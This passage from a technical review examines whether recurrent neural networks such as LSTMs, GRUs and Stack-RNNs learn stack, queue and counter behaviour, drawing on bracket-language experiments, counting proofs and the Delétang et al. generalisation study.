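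The saving does not depend on nesting. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) extended the construction in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* to other memories that hold a fixed number of symbols and change them in simple ways. One example is a sliding window over the most recent symbols, which is in effect a queue of fixed length because each new symbol enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. The window shifts in only one direction, so it needs no second copy of the slots. In their version, 256 units hold a window of 128 bits or a stack of 64 brackets of two types. Svete and colleagues conclude that nothing in the architecture of an RNN favours nested structure over other kinds, but they leave open what an RNN would learn in training.

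In a small experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs with the number of units from their formula on brackets of 2, 8, 32 and 128 types, nested up to three or five deep. The test strings were up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million training symbols, every network predicted closing brackets with an error below 0.0001. With 128 types and a depth of five, there are about 34 billion possible full stacks, far more than the training data could contain, so the networks had not simply memorised them.

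This is good evidence that LSTMs can learn a shallow stack and use it on strings longer than those in training. But the test strings were no deeper, so the experiment does not show whether the networks could handle more brackets open at once than they had seen in training.

### Why a depth bound does not help with copying

Limiting depth saves memory only if the stack or queue stays small while the string grows. A string of 10,000 brackets nested at most three deep never has more than three items on the stack at once, because brackets keep closing. When a network copies a string, nothing leaves the queue until the separator arrives. A string of 10,000 symbols therefore needs room for all 10,000, and limiting the size of the queue would mean limiting the length of the string.

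Reversing an arbitrary string has the same requirement, even though it uses a stack. The memory needed depends on how many symbols must be stored at once, so a queue that a network empties about as fast as it fills needs little memory, however long the input.

A sliding window does not solve the copying problem either, because it returns each symbol after a fixed delay. A window of 100 slots can copy strings of exactly 100 symbols by reading the last slot at every output step. If the string has 60 symbols, its first symbol is in slot 60 when the separator arrives, so the network needs something like the marker y in the one-number queue to find the front. If the string has 101 symbols, the first one has already dropped out of the window.

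### Failures well inside capacity

In the best-known experiments, the test strings are small enough to fit in the network's state, so these limits do not explain why trained networks fail on long strings. Delétang and colleagues trained simple RNNs and LSTMs with 256 units on binary strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The longest test string contains 500 bits, about a sixteenth of the 8,192 bits in the simple RNN's state.

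A network may not be able to use all 32 bits of each unit, so a fairer comparison allows for less efficient storage. Delétang and colleagues score a network by the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths, and guessing scores 50%. The table gives the score a network would get if it reversed a string by correctly returning as many of the most recent symbols as it could store and guessing the rest, ignoring any units needed for control.

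| How the network stores the string | Symbols held | Reversal score |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 bits of 256 units | 8,192 | 100% |
| One bit in each of 256 units | 256 | 92% |
| Hewitt and colleagues' stack in a simple RNN of 256 units | 64 | 67% |
| Enough for the longest training string | 40 | 61% |

The trained RNN scored 62.0% and the trained LSTM 60.9%. Both scores are close to that of a network that remembers 40 symbols, the length of the longest training string. A network could reach the same average in other ways, so this does not prove that either had learned a 40-symbol stack. But even the wasteful construction of Hewitt and colleagues, which drops the oldest symbols when the stack is full, would have done better than both.

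Copying gives the same result with larger networks. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They trained an LSTM and Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, to copy random strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Both networks learned to copy strings of the training lengths, but the share they copied without error fell to zero almost as soon as the strings became longer. A random string of 1,000 letters carries about 4,700 bits, which would fit in 147 numbers of 32 bits. When the training strings had up to 300 letters, the LSTM did not learn to copy them at all, although each carried at most about 1,400 bits.

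Direct measurements of memory in trained networks also suggest that capacity is not the main obstacle. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tuned each architecture's settings over hundreds or thousands of training runs. They found that simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs could all store about one real number from their input per hidden unit. They concluded that memory for the input does not limit performance in practice, and that the architectures differ mainly in how easy they are to train. Simple RNNs had slightly more capacity than the gated networks but were much harder to train.

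The test of input memory required a network to store a single vector that arrived all at once. A stack or queue has to take in symbols one at a time and keep them in order as others arrive and leave. A network with enough capacity to store the contents still has to learn those operations.

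## Counting: the part of stack behaviour that some networks learn

A stack that holds only one kind of item is the easiest to learn, because the network only needs to keep a count. LSTMs can learn from examples to count on sequences much longer than those they were trained on, though not indefinitely. GRUs and simple RNNs do much worse, which follows from their equations.

### Why a counter is less than a stack

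When all the items in a stack are identical, its height fully describes its contents, so a push only adds one to the height and a pop subtracts one. With two kinds of item, the height alone is not enough, because a stack of height 3 could hold any of eight sequences.

Adding counters does not give a machine the full power of a stack if it takes only one step per symbol. Weiss and colleagues prove this for palindromes with a marker in the middle. After n symbols, each counter has a value between −n and n, so a machine with q states and k counters has at most q(2n+1)^k configurations. The number of binary strings of length n grows faster, as 2^n. With ten states and two counters, for example, the machine has at most 7,290 configurations after 13 symbols, but there are 8,192 binary strings of that length. At least two strings must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, so it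 accepts the same second halves for both, although each string requires a different one.

The same argument rules out reversal, because the machine would return the same output for both strings. It also rules out Dyck-2, because the two strings can be different sequences of opening brackets, which need different sequences of closing brackets.

A single whole number could store a binary stack in its digits, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. But each push would have to multiply that number, and a counter machine can only add or subtract a fixed amount at each step.

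### How an LSTM cell adds and subtracts one

An LSTM computes three gates and a candidate value at each step, then updates its memory cell and hidden state. In the equations below, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each gate has its own weights.

| Part | LSTM equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = sigmoid(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f) |
| Input gate | i_t = sigmoid(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i) |
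| Output gate | o_t = sigmoid(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o) |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g) |
| Memory cell | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) |

The sigmoid function gives values between 0 and 1, and tanh gives values between −1 and 1. No squashing function acts on the sum that produces c_t, so an entry of the memory cell can grow far beyond 1. Weiss and colleagues show that one such entry works as a counter when the gates take their extreme values:

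| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | 1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

For a^n b^n, the input symbol alone determines the candidate, which is 1 for an a and −1 for a b. The hidden state shows whether the counter is at zero, because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is about 0.76. It does not reliably distinguish large counts, since tanh(10) and tanh(20) are almost equal, but checking for zero is enough for this language.

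A sigmoid never reaches 1 mathematically, but in 32-bit arithmetic its output rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and tanh does so at about 9. An LSTM with large enough weights can therefore count exactly, as the hand-built network of Lan and colleagues does. Weiss and colleagues expected training to reach this solution fairly easily because it needs extreme gate values, not finely tuned ones.

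### Why a GRU cannot do the same

The GRU's equations are as follows:

| Part | GRU equation |
|---|---|
| Update gate | z_t = sigmoid(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z) |
| Reset gate | r_t = sigmoid(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r) |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g (r_t ⊙ h_(t-1)) + b_g) |
| Hidden state | h_t = z_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + (1 − z_t) ⊙ g_t |

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and the candidate. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the new state does too. An LSTM can keep all of the old value and add all of the new one, but in a GRU the two weights must sum to 1. An LSTM whose input gate always equals one minus its forget gate cannot count for the same reason.

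A GRU can still count over a limited range by taking small steps, but each step needs a different gate value. Suppose it counts in steps of 0.01 by blending its state with a candidate value of 1. The update gate must then be 0.99 when the state is 0, 0.98 when the state is 0.5, and 0.9 when the state is 0.9. Training would have to find weights that produce all of these values precisely.

The simple RNN has a similar limit because tanh squashes its whole state. Counting in small steps keeps the values in the range where tanh is nearly linear, but larger counts leave that range and become distorted. With ReLU in place of tanh, the state has no upper limit and the network can count. Weiss and colleagues note that such networks are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

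Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple RNN cannot count in binary, with the sign of each unit representing one digit, if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. In a three-digit counter, for example, counting up from 1 (001) gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must push the middle unit higher than the "down" symbol does. From 3 (011), counting up gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so "up" must push that unit lower than "down" does. In a simple RNN, the difference between the two symbols' contributions is the same in every state, so the two conditions cannot both hold. A simple RNN can still count to a fixed limit, as in Korsky and Berwick's construction.

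### What trained networks do with a^n b^n

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject strings. The training strings had n up to 100 for a^n b^n and up to 50 for a^n b^n c^n. Recognising a^n b^n c^n takes two counters, one that goes up on a and down on b and another that goes up on b and down on c. Training continued until each network classified a held-out set of examples perfectly.

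| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | Correct up to n = 256, then rejects valid strings and accepts those with one extra b | Accepts one extra b above n = 38 and two extra above n = 97; rejects valid strings above n = 198 |
| a^n b^n c^n | Correct up to n = 100, then also accepts one extra b; rejects valid strings above n = 120 | Already accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's; rejects valid strings above n = 63 |

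The GRU therefore failed within its training range on both languages. In plots of the LSTM's memory cell, one entry rose with each a and fell with each b. For the language with three letters, the plots showed two such entries. The GRU's state had no counter as clear as these.

Weiss and colleagues also tested the networks on 1,000 random strings per language, with each block up to two symbols longer or shorter than a common n. The LSTM scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If the five possible offsets were equally likely, only about a fifth of the a^n b^n strings and a twenty-fifth of the a^n b^n c^n strings were valid. A network that rejected every string would then have scored about 80% on a^n b^n and 96% on a^n b^n c^n, beating the GRU on the second language. The lengths at which the networks began to fail are more informative than these scores.

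The LSTM failed because its gates did not quite reach their extreme values. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After n of each, 0.01n remains. At n = 50 the remainder is about half a step, and soon afterwards the counter would need an extra b to reach zero. By the same reasoning, an LSTM that is correct up to n = 256 has steps that differ by about 0.002. Such a small error has almost no effect at the training lengths, but it accumulates with every symbol.

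The range also depends on the training data. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained LSTMs on a^n b^n and similar languages with three or four letters. After every pass through the training data, they tested the network on longer and longer strings until it made five errors. Networks often generalised furthest when all training lengths were equally common, or when very short and very long strings were most common. A wider range of training lengths also helped. Extra hidden units made results more stable from one pass to the next but did not necessarily extend the range.

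### Brackets that open and close many times

In a^n b^n, the counter rises through the a's and then falls through the b's. Dyck-1 is harder because brackets can open and close in any valid order, so the counter may change direction many times. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. At each step the network had to predict which brackets could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

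They also used interleaved Dyck-1 languages, in which each bracket type must balance on its own but different types may cross, so ( [ ) ] is valid. These languages need one counter for each bracket type. The table gives the median percentage, over ten runs, of longer strings that each kind of network got right.

| Language | Memory needed | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | One counter | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
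| Two interleaved Dyck-1 languages | Two counters | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Six interleaved Dyck-1 languages | Six counters | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | A stack | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

An LSTM with only one hidden unit also learned Dyck-1. In the LSTMs trained on six bracket types, six of the eight memory-cell entries followed the number of open brackets of each type.

The second and fourth rows are closely comparable because Suzgun and colleagues generated the strings for both tasks from the same grammar and used networks with four hidden units. Only the correct answers differed. After ( [, either closing bracket is allowed in the interleaved language, but only the square one is allowed in Dyck-2. The LSTM's median score fell from 99.35% on the interleaved language to 0.20% on Dyck-2, which requires tracking the order in which the brackets opened.

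However, the Dyck-2 networks may simply have been too small. Under Hewitt and colleagues' construction, an LSTM with four units can hold a stack only two brackets deep. In *What Really Counts*, a doctoral thesis on counting in RNNs, El-Naggar (2024) reports that Dyck-1 training strings of the same lengths reach an average maximum depth of 8.5. The experiment is good evidence that small LSTMs learn counters much more readily than stacks, but it provides little evidence about larger LSTMs, which Hewitt and colleagues trained successfully on shallow nesting.

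### Strings of a thousand brackets

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", but their longest test strings had 100 brackets. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the Dyck-1 task in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, using networks with one hidden unit and adding 100 test strings of 1,000 brackets. They trained ten LSTMs, ten GRUs and 30 ReLU networks, again on strings of at most 50 brackets. They kept only the best ten ReLU networks because many had not learned the task at all.

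| Network | Correct at 52 to 100 brackets | Average position of first error at 1,000 brackets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

None of the LSTMs or GRUs correctly processed any of the strings of 1,000 brackets. One ReLU network got 4% of these strings right, and the other nine got none.

The LSTMs' counts may have been wrong long before their first wrong output, which came at position 917 on average. The task only requires the network to tell whether any bracket is open, so an inaccurate count causes no error while it is well above zero. According to El-Naggar, the correct count is zero at only 0.2% of positions in these strings, or about two positions per string, and one of those is always the end.

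A second test, which made the failures easier to interpret, used strings such as 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, where the count should return to zero at position 1,000. Most LSTMs made their first error slightly before that position. Most ReLU networks failed exactly there, though some failed earlier, and GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

A forget gate slightly below 1 would explain the LSTMs' early errors. Suppose the gate is 0.999 and everything else is exact. The cell loses a little of its contents at every step, so after 100 opening brackets it holds about 95.2 instead of 100. It then reaches zero after 91 closing brackets, nine too early. El-Naggar and colleagues found few networks with any gates at their extreme values, and training for 100 passes instead of 30 gave no further benefit.

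### Conditions for exact counting

A network can count exactly only if its weights satisfy precise relations. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) derives these relations for a network with one unit and no squashing function. At each step, this network multiplies its state by U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. Its state should be zero if and only if the string contains equal numbers of the two brackets, in any order.

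They proved that the network meets this requirement if and only if U = 1 and a = −b. Five short strings are enough to show that the conditions are necessary:

- The string ) must not end at zero, so b is not 0.
- The string must end at zero, so b + Ua = 0. Since b is not 0, U cannot be 0 either.
- The strings ( ) and must also end at zero. Setting their final states equal, dividing by U and rearranging gives b − a = U(b − a), so either U = 1 or a = b.
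- If a = b, the first equation gives U = −1. The string ( ( would then end at a − a = 0, and the network would wrongly treat it as balanced.

Only U = 1 remains, and the first equation then gives a = −b. Conversely, a network that meets both conditions counts exactly, because it always holds a × (number of opening brackets − number of closing brackets).

They trained such networks to report whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. Networks trained on all strings of 2 brackets averaged 69.0% on strings of 50 brackets, and those trained on strings of up to 8 brackets averaged 92.7%. The weights moved closer to the two conditions with longer training strings but did not meet them.

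El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, extended the proof to a single ReLU unit, with the added condition that *a* is positive. The unit's state cannot fall below zero, so surplus closing brackets have no effect and the unit accepts strings such as `)`. It is therefore an exact counter for a language slightly larger than Dyck-1.

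### The correct counter is not where the loss is lowest

El-Naggar and colleagues then set a ReLU network to the exact weights and varied them slightly. The network counted furthest at the exact values, but the loss was lower at other values nearby. This was true for two standard loss functions, mean squared error and cross-entropy. Even if gradient descent worked perfectly, it would therefore move the weights away from the correct counter.

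El-Naggar also started training from the exact weights. Before training, the network got every string of 1,000 brackets right. After training on strings of up to 50 brackets, it got an average of 1.2% of the 1,000-bracket strings right when the loss was mean squared error, and 2.9% when it was cross-entropy.

The output layer is part of the explanation. A sigmoid output never exactly equals a target of 0 or 1, so even a perfect counter has some loss, and training keeps changing its weights. When El-Naggar replaced the sigmoid in the linear network with a function that clips the output to between 0 and 1, the perfect counter had zero loss and kept its weights. But results from random starting weights were unreliable. After training on strings of up to 8 brackets, some runs scored 100% on strings of 50 and others scored 50%, no better than guessing.

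LSTMs have the same problem. Lan and colleagues found that their hand-built LSTM for a^n b^n is not at a minimum of the standard loss, even with an added penalty on large weights. They proposed minimising description length instead, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using its predictions. They write each weight as a fraction, so simple values take fewer bits. For example, 0.4 (2/5) takes 13 bits and 0.401 (401/1000) takes 41, although a penalty on size treats the two almost equally. The hand-built LSTM is at an optimum of this new objective.

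Description length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead used an evolutionary search that varied the weights and structure of the network. The search found small networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and several other languages, and the researchers proved some of them correct for inputs of every length. A search can therefore find exact counters from examples, but this one needed a different objective and method from ordinary training.

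### Adding a counter by hand

The counter can also be built into the network, which then only has to learn when to use it. El-Naggar designed a module with a push input and a pop input. If the stronger input exceeds its threshold, the module changes the count by exactly one, up for a push and down for a pop. The count never goes below zero, and a second counter records attempts to pop at zero, which in Dyck-1 indicate an unmatched closing bracket. El-Naggar describes the module as a rudimentary stack with no memory, since it tracks the stack's height but not its contents.

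These operations change the count in whole-number steps and have no useful gradients, so El-Naggar assigned artificial ones. The module passes back a gradient of 1 for a push and −1 for a pop, as if the count changed smoothly. When a pop occurs at zero, the module sends the gradient to the second counter instead.

El-Naggar trained networks with this module on strings of 2 and 4 brackets and tested them on strings of up to 12. The best version trained entirely from random weights averaged 85.2%, compared with 80.1% for the best ordinary LSTM. Individual runs ranged from 50% to 100%. Placing the module beside a simple RNN, GRU or LSTM gave averages between 51% and 76%.

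The module counts perfectly, so all remaining errors came from the layers that control it and read its output. In the version with a sigmoid output, keeping the input layer fixed and training only the output layer gave 100% in every run. Training both layers from random weights averaged 55%. The built-in counter eliminated drift, but the network still had to learn which bracket should trigger which operation.

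### What "learned to count" means

The LSTMs in these studies learned something more general than their training examples. The values in their memory cells rose and fell with the input, and the networks often remained correct at twice the training length. But the strength of a claim that a network has learned to count depends on how the network was tested. Reports should state the lengths of the longest training and test strings, as well as the largest count, because a long string of brackets may never have more than a few open at once. The test should include strings that are wrong by a single symbol, since such strings revealed the GRU's errors in the experiments of Weiss and colleagues.

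To recognise a^n b^n, a network needs to remember only how many a's it has read, because they are all identical. Even a perfect result would therefore not be evidence of a stack. The same applies to Dyck-1 at any depth. A network that handles a^n b^n c^n recognises a language that no machine with a single stack can recognise, but it may still be unable to reverse three arbitrary symbols.

Some tasks with two kinds of bracket do not require a stack either. Suzgun and colleagues trained an LSTM with four hidden units to predict the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it often reached perfect accuracy. A string that lacks only its last symbol has exactly one unclosed bracket. If the number of round brackets so far is odd, the missing bracket is round, and otherwise it is square. A finite automaton with two states can therefore solve this task without even a counter.

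## How stack and queue behaviour is tested, and what the largest study found

Researchers test for stack and queue behaviour by having a network accept or reject a whole string, predict the next symbol, or transform one string into another. Each format can miss certain failures, so the same architecture can look better in one test than in another. The largest study, by Delétang and colleagues, used string transformation, and simple RNNs and LSTMs failed every task that required a stack or a queue.

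### Accepting or rejecting a string

The recognition format matches the theory most closely, because formal language theory classifies languages by the machines that recognise them. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues recommend it for that reason in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024). They point out that experiments on string transformation provide evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the Chomsky hierarchy.

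The main difficulty is choosing the strings that the network should reject. A random string usually breaks the rules of a language in an obvious way. Suppose the valid strings consist of some bits, a marker and the same bits reversed. A random string of 0s, 1s and markers will usually contain several markers, so a network can reject it without comparing any bits. Delétang and colleagues avoided accept-or-reject tests because there is no general way to construct a sufficient finite set of negative examples.

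Butoi and colleagues make half of their negative examples by editing valid strings and the other half by generating strings at random. Half of the edited strings receive one edit, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol at a random position. A membership test then discards any edited string that is still valid. The edited strings are harder to classify. On two of the languages, a transformer made most of its mistakes on strings one or two edits away from a valid one.

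Accept-or-reject training also gives the network little information. Each string provides a single bit, which arrives after the last symbol, so the gradient has to pass back through the whole string. Butoi and colleagues trained 20 simple RNNs on Even Pairs, a task that in effect requires checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. With accept-or-reject labels alone, none scored above 52% on strings of up to 500 symbols. Some simple RNNs reached 100% when they also had to predict which symbols could come next. Across all languages, however, no extra training objective helped consistently.

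### Predicting the next symbol

In language modelling, the network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Delétang and colleagues explain that the correct probabilities can depend on the string's length. For example, if a palindrome of a's and b's begins with a, the next symbol must be a if the length is 2, but a and b are equally likely if the length is 3. A network trained on some lengths cannot infer the correct probabilities for others, so a poor score on longer strings may not indicate a memory failure.

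Other researchers train the network to predict the set of symbols that could validly come next, as Suzgun and colleagues did in their bracket experiments. This set does not depend on the length of the test strings, but it gives the network extra help. In Dyck-2, the only closing bracket in the set is the one that matches the top of the stack, so the set reveals the top at every step. A network that succeeds with this help might not learn the same behaviour from strings alone.

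How much the set of valid next symbols helps varies between languages. In a palindrome without a middle marker, 0 and 1 are always valid next symbols, so the set shows only whether the string could end at that point.

Average scores can mislead in both versions because many predictions need no memory. For example, any symbol may come next while a network reads the first half of a marked reversal. Suzgun and colleagues avoid this problem with all-or-nothing scoring.

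### Random strings are often shallow

Random bracket strings test stack behaviour less thoroughly than their length suggests. If every balanced string of a given length is equally likely, about half of the closing brackets immediately follow the opening brackets they match. With two types of bracket, a network that remembered only the previous symbol and otherwise guessed would get about 75% of the closing brackets right.

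The greatest depth of such a string grows, on average, only with the square root of its length. It is about 11 for strings of 100 brackets and 38 for strings of 1,000, although a string of 1,000 could reach 500. A test on much longer strings may therefore require a stack only slightly deeper than those in training. El-Naggar and colleagues avoided this in one test by using 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones.

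Length and depth also vary together in random data, which makes it hard to tell which causes a failure. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, studied this kind of problem in finite automata that choose their transitions at random. One of their automata produces either a string of a's or a string with an odd number of b's. Making the strings with b's rarer also changes the average length of the training strings. If a network then does badly on strings with b's, the cause may be too few examples, the change in length, or the difficulty of the pattern itself.

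Researchers usually generate data from many automata and check whether networks do better on features that occur more often. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared this approach with one that fixes exactly how many times a feature occurs. For each state of the automaton, their algorithm calculates the probability of finishing the string with any given number of further occurrences. It then uses these probabilities to choose each transition.

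The study sampled 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and trained LSTMs and transformers on the resulting data. When it controlled how often a symbol occurred, a network's error on that symbol fell as the symbol became more common. In the uncontrolled data, the error rose at first and peaked at about 250 occurrences. Rare symbols looked easy there because the automata that rarely produced them were easier to learn.

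The lesson also applies to bracket tests, although these experiments did not include stacks or queues. A network may fail on deeply nested strings because of their depth or because they are usually long. A controlled test would vary the depth while keeping the length fixed. Butoi and colleagues already use a version of the same algorithm to control the length of strings from regular languages.

### Transforming one string into another

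In this format, the network reads an input string and must produce an output string, such as the input reversed. Each input has only one correct output, so researchers do not need negative examples or probabilities. The network also gets feedback on each output symbol during training.

However, the network never has to detect an invalid input, and it may not have to determine when to stop. Delétang and colleagues follow each input with one blank symbol for every symbol in the correct output, and the network produces its output while it reads the blanks. In the reversal task, the number of blanks therefore equals the length of the string. If a network's internal stack still seemed to hold a symbol when it should be empty, as the slightly inaccurate one-number stack did, the test would end before the network returned that symbol.

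### The design of the largest study

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. Nearly a third of them were part of a separate experiment on longer training and more layers. In the main comparison, each result for a simple RNN or LSTM comes from 30 training runs, with ten random starting points at each of three learning rates.

The reversal scores given earlier come from these experiments, which used training inputs of up to 40 symbols and test inputs of up to 500. Each network trained for a million steps, with 128 newly generated sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. A shortage of examples at the training lengths is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

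For each architecture and task, Delétang and colleagues report the average percentage of output symbols that the best run got right, and they count 90% or more as success. Guessing scores 50% on most tasks and 20% on those with five possible output symbols.

The researchers also tested networks with explicit memory. The Stack-RNN adds an external stack to a simple RNN, and the Tape-RNN adds a tape that the network can read and write while moving in either direction. The researchers kept the memory size fixed during training but increased it for the longer tests.

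### One stack-manipulation input

The stack-manipulation task follows the definition of a stack most directly. The input lists the initial contents of a stack from bottom to top, followed by push and pop operations. The network must then output the final contents from top to bottom. The table shows how the stack changes for the input 0, 0, 1, pop, push 1, push 0.

| Input symbol | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
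|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 |
| pop | 0 0 |
| push 1 | 0 0 1 |
| push 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

The correct output is 0, 1, 0, 0. A counter could track only the height of the stack, which is 4 at the end. A memory of the most recent inputs would not be enough either, because after two more pops the answer would be 0, 0, the first two symbols of the input.

### What the networks scored

The table gives the best scores on this task and three others. In duplication, the network must output the input string twice. In bucket sort, it must sort a string made up of five different symbols, so guessing scores 20%, compared with 50% on the other tasks.

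| Task | Memory that is enough | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack manipulation | A stack | 56.0 | 59.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal | A stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplication | A queue or tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Bucket sort | Five counters | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

All four architectures scored 100% on the four regular tasks, which a finite automaton can solve, so the simple RNN and LSTM could generalise to longer strings when the amount of information they had to store did not grow. The LSTM's success on bucket sort is consistent with evidence that LSTMs can count, because a network needs to know only how many times each symbol occurred to sort a string.

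The simple RNN did worse on duplication than on reversal. Its reversal score is what a network would get by storing 40 symbols and guessing the rest. That strategy would score about the same on duplication, but the simple RNN did no better than chance there. This may be because reversal begins with the most recent symbols, while duplication begins with those the network has had to store the longest.

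The blanks do not seem to have caused the failures. Delétang and colleagues repeated these experiments with networks that received their own previous output at each step instead of a blank. The simple RNN then scored 58.0% on stack manipulation, 63.1% on reversal and 50.3% on duplication, and the LSTM scored 56.9%, 59.4% and 51.7% on the same tasks.

Adding an external stack did not enable networks to solve every task that needs one. The Stack-RNN scored 96.1% on arithmetic with nested brackets but only 56.2% on equations with an unknown value. Delétang and colleagues classify both tasks as context-free, but solving the equations also requires the network to track the calculation for every possible value of the unknown at once.

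### How the Stack-RNN used its stack

A high score does not prove that a network uses its memory as intended. Delétang and colleagues also tested a network with a nondeterministic stack, which keeps track of many possible stack contents at once. It scored 100% on the task of filling in a missing symbol in a string repeated twice. When they reduced the stack to a single cell, the network still solved the task perfectly, so it could not have been storing the string one symbol per cell.

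They therefore examined what some of their Stack-RNNs did at each step. A Stack-RNN assigns weights to three actions: push, pop and leave the stack unchanged. On an unseen reversal input of 100 symbols, the network pushed at every step until the first blank and then popped until the end, which is the standard algorithm. The RNN's hidden states clustered by the last input symbol, which suggests that the stack held the rest of the string.

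The learned actions also made sense on other tasks:

- In arithmetic with nested brackets, the network pushed its current result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. It left the stack unchanged while reading numbers and operators.
- When checking whether a string contained an even number of a symbol, which needs no stack, the network never pushed anything.
- In bucket sort, the network blended pushing with leaving the stack unchanged, and so used the stack as several counters at once.

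This is much stronger evidence of stack behaviour than a test score, because the actions follow the right algorithm. But the network learned this algorithm only when the training strings were long enough. Stack-RNNs trained to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols did not generalise. Delétang and colleagues suggest that these networks memorised the small set of possible strings.

### How much the study shows

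Reporting the best of 30 runs makes failures more convincing, because bad luck is unlikely to explain 30 failed runs, but it can also hide failures behind one success. On stack manipulation, reversal and duplication, the simple RNN and LSTM averaged within two percentage points of their best scores. The Stack-RNN varied more, averaging 93.8% on stack manipulation and 96.2% on reversal, with standard deviations of 15.1 and 12.1 points. Some of its runs therefore fell well short of a working stack. The Tape-RNN averaged only 66.9% on stack manipulation, although its best run scored 100%.

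Scoring each symbol separately can make failures look like partial successes. A score of 62% on reversal is only 12 points above guessing. The 90% threshold for success is also fairly lenient, because a network could meet it while making 50 mistakes in every 500-symbol output. This leniency does not affect the successes on stack manipulation, reversal and duplication, where the best memory-equipped networks scored 100%.

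The study used essentially one training setup. The simple RNNs and LSTMs had a single layer of fixed size, and the researchers used the same optimiser throughout and no regularisation, which can help networks generalise. A different setup might have produced weights that worked, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge: "we were simply unable to find such a configuration with our training protocol."

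The longest test inputs had 500 symbols, and some networks that counted as successful became slightly less accurate as inputs grew longer. Delétang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to small numerical errors that build up over time. They say that they cannot strictly claim success at every length without extracting the automata that the networks implement.

The evidence on queues is less direct because none of the networks had a queue. The Tape-RNN solved duplication, but it had an action that jumped left or right by exactly the length of the input, which suits this task. It could also receive extra steps to rearrange its tape before answering. Simple RNNs, LSTMs and Stack-RNNs did not learn to copy long strings, but the study did not test whether adding a queue would have solved the problem.

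### Testing similar tasks by accepting or rejecting strings

Butoi and colleagues turned most of these tasks into accept-or-reject tests. In their version of stack manipulation, for example, each string contains the initial stack, the operations and a proposed final stack, and the network must decide whether the final stack is correct. For each of 18 languages, they trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500.

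For every language, the study trained 80 networks of each architecture. Half used validation strings of up to 40 symbols, which shows how an architecture generalises without guidance about longer strings. The other half used validation strings of up to 80 symbols, which helps to select networks that work beyond the training lengths and so better indicates whether the architecture can learn the task at all.

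Two results on regular tasks differed from the earlier ones. On Even Pairs, Delétang and colleagues' simple RNNs and LSTMs had scored 100% from every starting point. When Butoi and colleagues used short validation strings and the best training objective, their simple RNNs averaged 60% and their LSTMs 83%, although some runs still reached 100%. The test format is unlikely to explain the difference, because both versions require a single yes-or-no answer at the end of the string. The later networks had five layers instead of one and trained on 10,000 fixed strings instead of 128 million new ones, and either change could have made training less reliable.

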